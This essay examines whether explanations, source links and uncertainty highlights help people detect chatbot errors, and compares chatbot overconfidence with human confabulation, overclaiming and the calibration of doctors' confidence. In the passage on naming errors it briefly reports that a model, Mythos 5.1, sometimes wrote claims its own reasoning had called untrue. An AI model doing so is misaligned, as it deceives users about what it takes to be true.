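A chatbot's answer usually comes with an explanation and increasingly with links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the two in a preregistered experiment with 308 Americans. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not run their own searches.

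| Provided with the answer | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Sources | 68% | 27% |
| Explanation and sources | 77% | 20% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone made people less likely to accept wrong answers or reject right ones, though the second effect may be due to chance. These rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.45 with neither explanations nor sources and 0.53 with sources alone, where 0.5 is chance. The scores are low partly because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study had answered wrongly.

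Because chatbots normally explain their answers, the most realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 83% to 77%, a smaller drop than when the answers had no explanation.

Three of the twelve explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, it wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent.

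These contradictions were not marked, and marking them might help more people notice them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues recommend trying this but didn't test it. Their experiment also included no correct answers with contradictory explanations, so it couldn't measure whether contradictions make people reject correct answers too. If a model gave the right answer but got a supporting detail wrong, a prominent warning might lead people to reject it.

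### Links that nobody opens

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened any of the links, and only 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had them. People opened links about as often for right answers as for wrong ones, so they seem to have had no cue for when checking was most worthwhile.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open any. Those who opened links also spent about twice as long on each question, and they may have been more careful to begin with. Although the sources were generally accurate and relevant, people who opened them still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time.

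Unopened links can also make an answer look better supported. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Only 32% of those final answers were right. Several participants said that the mere presence of sources made a response more credible.

The links in this experiment were better than some that chatbots provide. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues checked that all the links were real. They cite earlier work in which AI search engines often made statements their sources didn't support and ChatGPT invented medical references. In their preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT directly, and some found links that didn't open or didn't contain the relevant information.

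Opening a link could still determine whether a user caught an error. One person in that study asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. She accepted its answer at first, then corrected it after checking the sources.

### When unmarked text looks safe

Highlighting some words can make the others seem verified. One programmer in the code experiment said of unmarked code, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." That assumption is more reasonable when the highlights catch more of the errors.

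Suppose 10 of the 100 claims in a report are wrong. A reader used to check 30 claims at random, which would catch about three of the errors. Now a program flags 15 claims, and she checks only those.

| | Good flags | Poor flags |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 15 flagged claims | 6 | 2 |
| Errors among the 85 unflagged claims | 4 | 8 |
| Chance that an unflagged claim is wrong | 4.7% | 9.4% |

The good flags let her catch twice as many errors with half the work. When the flags are poor, she catches fewer errors than she did without any, and the claims she now trusts are barely less likely to be wrong. She may soon stop looking at the poor flags, because 13 of the 15 are false alarms.

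The programmers' edits don't clearly show this false reassurance. When the edit highlights were present, the programmers left 87% of unmarked tokens unchanged. They left 79% of all tokens unchanged without highlights, but that figure includes the tokens most in need of editing. Excluding those tokens from the published averages gives about 87% for the rest, so the highlights don't seem to have made people less likely to edit unmarked code. This estimate is rough because the averages combine three different problems.

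Highlights also can't mark code that is missing. One of the solutions added an unwanted zero to every result. Deleting the highlighted zero made the code pass all the tests the programmers had, but it still didn't handle a special case it should have covered. Three of the nine programmers who had edit highlights for this problem submitted it that way, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. The highlights didn't prevent the oversight, though it isn't clear that they caused it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest margin notes to show where something may be missing.

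*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a newer experiment, found a similar risk in written answers. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens increased people's overall agreement with the AI without improving their ability to detect errors. A more structured "relation-level" display didn't increase agreement, but people reported relying more on the AI, including its information about uncertainty. They were also less likely to open links or search the web, possibly because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

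*PaperTrail* (2026), by contrast, cites an earlier experiment in which token-level marks made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but often slowed them down and didn't reliably help them decide when to trust the AI. The effect of colored words probably depends on which words the program marks and what readers think an unmarked word means.

### Evidence from everyday use

There is little evidence from outside controlled experiments. The four main experiments here used short tasks chosen by researchers, so they can't show whether people would still look at the marks after months of use. Vasconcelos and colleagues called for long-term studies of programmers doing their normal work, and in 2025 Kim, Vaughan and colleagues still saw a need for more research on reliance in real-world settings.

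Companies have released some of these displays anyway. By 2023, OpenAI's online playground, a site for trying out its models, could color tokens by their probability. ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot can all link to sources. The availability of these features doesn't show that users catch more errors, and participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues seldom visited the pages their chatbot linked to.

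A company could test a display by giving it to a random half of its users and checking a sample of the answers users received for errors. If the display worked as an error cue, users who had it would open sources or ask again more often than users who didn't after wrong answers, but only slightly more often after right ones. Counting clicks wouldn't be enough, because a display that made people doubt every answer would also increase clicks.

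## Do human experts confabulate just as fluently?

Highlights, links and confidence scores are meant to restore the signs of doubt that people expect from a human adviser. But people also give false accounts fluently and without apparent doubt. Psychologists call this *confabulation* when the speaker doesn't mean to deceive and doesn't notice a gap in their knowledge. If experts confabulate as often and as smoothly as chatbots, readers who turn to chatbots instead lose fewer signs of error than they may think.

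### Confabulation after brain damage

The term "confabulation" comes from medicine. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, whose memory is poor because of damage to the front of his brain. He correctly says that he is married with four children, but he also says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. When someone asks how he can have four children after four months, he replies that they are adopted, which is also false. Henry believes both answers, and when asked about the contradiction he adds another false detail instead of hesitating.

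A listener who doesn't know the patient may not notice a confabulation. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (2015) describes MG, a patient who told the radiologist while waiting for a brain scan that he had brought a friend to the neurology department, and that the friend's doctor had noticed MG had symptoms too and sent him for a scan. The friend didn't exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Most confabulations are similarly plausible, because patients build them from habits and familiar events.

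Some of the best-known cases involve split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the main connection between the brain's two halves to treat epilepsy. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to his right. His right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The speaking half of his brain had no information about the snow, but when the experimenter asked about the shovel, he answered at once that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

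These cases suggest that producing a plausible account and checking it are partly separate abilities, so a person can keep producing plausible accounts when the checking fails. They don't show how often experts with healthy brains confabulate.

### Invented reasons for one's own choices

Healthy people can confabulate about why they chose something. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings and tended to pick the rightmost pair. When the researchers asked why, no shopper mentioned position. Instead, shoppers praised features such as softness or color.

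Bortolotti discusses two other readings of this result. The position of the stockings may have made the pair they chose look brighter to some shoppers, who then reported their reason correctly. Others may have thought the researchers wanted a justification for the choice rather than its cause. She still thinks most people gave a mistaken explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the group, but not that any particular shopper's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show that an individual's reason was false in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the pictures on some trials, and then asked participants why they had chosen the face they now saw. Many missed the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, which the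 researchers call *choice blindness*. In a later experiment with jam and tea, people noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall.

According to The Psychologist, the reasons people gave for their real choices and for swapped ones didn't differ in emotion, detail or confidence, so a listener had little warning that a reason was false. A chatbot's tone is similarly even, though a preference for a face is a much vaguer subject than a date or a court case.

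Some people may notice more than they admit. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a 2025 study that measured people's pupils as well as their behavior, concludes that many participants detect the false outcome. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic they found various faces and later explained some of the ratings. The researchers had altered three of each person's ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. People missed about 41% of these changes but seldom adopted the altered ratings as their own. When the researchers said that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, people gave the altered rating only 3% of the time.

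### Claiming to know things that don't exist

People who consider themselves knowledgeable also claim to recognize invented terms. Psychologists call this *overclaiming*. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) found that people who rated their own financial knowledge highly were more likely to claim knowledge of financial concepts that don't exist, regardless of how much they actually knew. The invented terms included "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", according to The NESS (2015). The pattern was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed in biology.

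These claims don't seem to be a deliberate attempt to impress. The paper's summary, excerpted in MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015), describes an experiment in which an easy quiz made people feel more expert in geography than a hard one did. Those who took the easy quiz then claimed familiarity with more places that don't exist.

The same three researchers report in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024) that true experts overclaim less, while people who merely see themselves as experts overclaim more. Real expertise protects against overclaiming most when people also think highly of their own knowledge.

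Claiming to know a term also isn't the same as making up details about it. A person who claims to know about pre-rated stocks might hesitate if asked what they were. Chatbots do make up details, as when Gemini listed changes to a UNESCO charter that didn't exist. A fair comparison would ask people and chatbots to explain the same invented terms.

### Doctors' confidence on hard cases

Experts could still warn their listeners by being less confident when they are likely to be wrong. Meyer and colleagues (2013) tested this with 118 American general internists, who diagnosed two easier and two harder cases from written descriptions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

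Less experienced doctors and dentists show a similar pattern. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023) compared easy and difficult cases, and *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) reports results for seven cases. For the dental study, the table compares the cases that the most and the fewest participants got right.

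| Group | Right, easier | Right, harder | Confidence, easier | Confidence, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internists | 55% | 6% | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Medical interns | 65% | 40% | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Dentists and dental students | 70% | 35% | 7.2 | 6.3 |

Confidence ratings fell by slightly less than one point in each group, but accuracy fell by 25 percentage points among interns and about 50 among internists. If a rating of 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, the internists overestimated their accuracy on the harder cases by 58 percentage points.

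These results seriously weaken the claim that human experts signal doubt when they are wrong. A patient who heard a confidence of 6.4 instead of 7.2 would hardly guess that the chance of a correct diagnosis had fallen from more than half to about one in 17. But the internists' results come from only two hard cases, which almost everyone got wrong, and most medical problems are presumably easier.

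The choice of cases also affects whether doctors look overconfident. When doctors' confidence changes little with difficulty, it will be too high on hard cases and may be too low on easy ones. If the internists' pattern held for cases that 95% of them got right, their confidence would be about 7.8, and they would look underconfident.

Confidence can still help separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025) found that clinicians assessing facial skin lesions tended to be right when they were more confident, whatever their experience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), both experts and models were more accurate when they were more confident. But the models' confidence came from the probabilities they assigned to text, which a reader of their answers would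 not have seen.

Doctors can also show doubt through what they do. The internists studied by Meyer and colleagues asked for reference materials more often on harder cases. But those who were more confident asked for fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence could prevent the check that would expose an error. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), medical residents found the cases they got wrong more complex than the ones they got right, and put more effort into them. But they wanted extra resources for 68% of wrong diagnoses and 59% of right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A colleague who saw only their requests for help would have learned little about which diagnoses to check.

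### People and chatbots on the same questions

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked both how well they expected to do. The tasks were predicting football results and Oscar winners, recognizing quick sketches, and answering two sets of two-option questions. One set was difficult trivia, and the other was about a university the researchers didn't name, so nobody could look up the answers.

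On the last three tasks, participants estimated their score before and after the main round. They were given the right answers to practice questions beforehand, but got no feedback in the main round. Each cell shows the average estimate before the task, the average estimate afterwards and, in brackets, the actual score.

| | Sketches (20) | Trivia (22) | University (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 → 12.9 (12.4) | 11.2 → 9.7 (11.5) | 18.0 → 16.7 (15.5) |
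| ChatGPT | 13.2 → 16.1 (12.5) | 17.1 → 17.2 (13.8) | 22.7 → 22.9 (16.3) |
| Gemini | 10.0 → 14.4 (0.9) | 14.8 → 16.5 (9.8) | 17.8 → 20.2 (16.7) |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 14.1 → 15.1 (16.2) | 18.9 → 20.3 (19.3) |
| Claude Haiku | – | 14.8 → 13.7 (13.2) | 18.0 → 17.5 (14.1) |

Gemini recognized fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, then raised its estimate of its score to about 14. ChatGPT's estimates, which were already too high, also rose after every task.

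Each time, people lowered their estimates of their scores after answering the questions. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes Cash's example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15 and then estimate about 16. Cash and colleagues suggest that people notice how hard a task feels while doing it, and that chatbots have no such experience to draw on.

Lowering an estimate doesn't always make it more accurate, though. On the trivia questions, people's first estimate was about right, but their second was below the 11 correct answers they could expect from guessing. They seem to have reacted to the difficulty of the questions without knowing how many they had got wrong. Claude Haiku also lowered its estimates on both sets of questions and became more accurate about its score, so this difference between people and chatbots doesn't hold for every chatbot.

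Apart from the before-and-after comparisons, people had no clear advantage over the chatbots. In 24 comparisons of how close estimated scores were to actual scores, the chatbots were more accurate 13 times, equally accurate four times and less accurate seven times. The results were similar for confidence in individual answers. On the trivia questions, people's confidence ratings had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance, while the chatbots' ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. On the sketches, both did much better, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.79.

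The participants were ordinary Americans, not experts, and Cash and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them with leading chatbots may be unfair to people. The chatbots date from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse. Both people and chatbots gave their confidence as a number. In ordinary conversation, a person might pause or sound unsure unprompted before a wrong answer, whereas most chatbots in earlier tests seldom expressed doubt unless instructed to.

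### Confabulation, bullshit or neither?

The names people give to chatbots' errors imply different motives. Axios' *AI is overconfident even when wrong, says report* presented Cash and colleagues' results as a sign that AI may be lying. But lying means saying something you believe is false, and the experiments measured only how far confidence exceeded accuracy.

"Confabulation" suggests that the speaker does not intend to deceive, but lacks some information and fills the gap without noticing. The natural remedies are therefore to supply the information or make the gap easier to notice. The comparison is imperfect because Bortolotti's confabulators sincerely believe their stories, and it is unclear whether a language model believes anything.

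Her definition does capture a fault that error rates miss, because she counts an account as confabulation if it lacks support from the relevant evidence, even if it happens to be true. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, likewise allows for true confabulations and attributes the fault to how the apparent memory arose. In that sense, a chatbot that guesses a stranger's birthday has the same fault whether or not the guess is right, although a test would mark a lucky guess correct.

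Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), of the University of Glasgow, prefer the term "bullshit", which Magnus also used for speech without concern for truth. The Decoder's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading "soft bullshit"* summarizes their argument that "hallucination" implies a chatbot has misperceived something, although it perceives nothing and developers designed it to produce text that resembles human writing. They call its output "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead. "Hard" bullshit would also involve deceiving the audience about the speaker's aims. Whether ChatGPT does this depends partly on whether it can have intentions.

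If indifference to truth is the problem, giving chatbots more facts may not be enough to solve it. Developers would also have to change what training rewards, for instance by penalizing confident errors. The three philosophers warn that calling errors "hallucinations" makes people overestimate chatbots and suggests solutions that may not work.

No single term fits all chatbot errors. A gap in knowledge may explain the errors that remained after every rewording in tests by Kim and colleagues, but it is a weaker explanation for the errors that a rewording corrected. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote claims that it had described as untrue in its reasoning, which is neither misperception nor an unnoticed gap. Signals inside many models also help predict which answers are right. When such information exists but doesn't affect the wording, "bullshit" may therefore describe the text fairly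 well, even if it exaggerates how little the model represents about truth.

Researchers haven't settled on a replacement for "hallucination". Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", though that word can suggest deliberate invention. The philosophers Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry criticize mental metaphors for chatbots' mistakes. Without such a metaphor, developers can still test for an error's cause and choose a remedy without assuming a motive. *Both humans and AI hallucinate* (Bentley and Naughtin, 2023) partly takes this approach by describing an AI hallucination as a failed attempt to predict a suitable response. That description is safe but vague, since it doesn't distinguish a missing fact from a badly worded question.

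### Which differences hold up?

One proposed difference is that chatbots sound equally sure about everything, while experts become less certain as they move away from what they know. Chatbots' stated confidence has been well measured. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025), GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or higher to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Four of the five answers with lower scores were wrong, so a low score was a good warning, but most errors came without one. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) also found that models' stated confidence was above 80 out of 100 almost regardless of accuracy.

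Part of this evenness comes from how researchers ask. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reduced overconfidence by asking models for their confidence first and for the answer separately, which also made their ratings vary with difficulty more as people's do. Experts' ratings, such as the internists', were also fairly even. Overclaiming rises with how much people think they know about a subject, which may differ from how much they actually know. A direct test would have the same experts and chatbots answer questions inside and outside the experts' field, and record the experts' voices as well as their ratings.

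The second difference is that a chatbot can invent precise details that a reader could look up, such as a court citation, which few lawyers would invent by accident. People invent details too. Henry supplied a length of marriage, MG gave a whole sequence of events, and false reasons in the choice-blindness experiment were as detailed as true ones. But these were memories and preferences, which a listener usually can't look up. The contrast is plausible but rests on examples. Measuring it would require comparing the rate of invented citations in chatbots' work with the rate in work that people wrote without AI.

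A chatbot can make more errors than a human expert even if it is wrong less often, because it answers far more questions. Suppose an adviser answers 20 questions a day and gets 10% wrong, while a chatbot answers a million a day and gets 2% wrong. The adviser makes two errors a day and the chatbot makes 20,000, although each person who asks the chatbot is less likely to get a wrong answer. The chatbot's scale is a larger problem if many people receive the same error, because they may then confirm it for one another.

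Different chatbots may share weaknesses. In Cash and colleagues' trivia study, most pairs of chatbots tended to be overconfident about the same questions, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.83. The correlations between chatbots and people were close to zero, so a person might have given a more useful second opinion than another chatbot. But on the sketches and the university questions, people and chatbots were often overconfident about the same items, so this advantage depends on the task.

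A human expert also has a known field of competence. A patient can expect a cardiologist to know more about hearts than about skin. Research on overclaiming partly supports this, because real expertise makes people less likely to claim knowledge they don't have. A chatbot's limits are harder to guess. In Cash and colleagues' studies, one version of Gemini picked more Oscar winners than people did. A later version recognized hardly any sketches after predicting it would recognize ten, so its prediction gave little warning. Those models are old, and nobody yet knows how well users can learn a current chatbot's limits.

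Reputation and liability give human experts a reason to avoid confident errors, but the size of that effect is only argued here, not measured. Sah and colleagues' experiments suggest that an adviser loses trust over a confident mistake only if people learn about it. Liability might also lead an expert to hedge everything, which protects her without telling her client what to check. A lawyer who files an AI error in court may have to pay, which gives the lawyer a reason to check, whether or not the developer has a reason to make the chatbot express doubt.

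Finally, people may learn from correction in a way that chatbots don't. Many of Cash and colleagues' results are relevant to this claim, but they don't test it, because participants got no corrections in the main round. In the study of medical interns, which did provide feedback, confidence explained 6% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases without feedback and 22% with detailed feedback. On difficult cases, it explained 1% in both groups. So even with feedback, experts in training may not learn when to doubt themselves on difficult cases, where they most need to.

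Marinsek and colleagues describe patients who deny that they are paralyzed. Some with damage to the right side of the brain still overestimated their ability to perform a task just after failing at it, much as Gemini did with the sketches. Healthy people can do better. After a warning, participants in Sagana and colleagues' study seldom gave the altered ratings as their own.

A doctor who learns from a mistake can apply the lesson to her next patient. A chatbot can use a correction within the same conversation, and some products save notes for later ones, but the underlying model doesn't change until its developers retrain it. Retraining can change the model's answers for every user at once, but only if someone notices the error and the new training doesn't introduce others.
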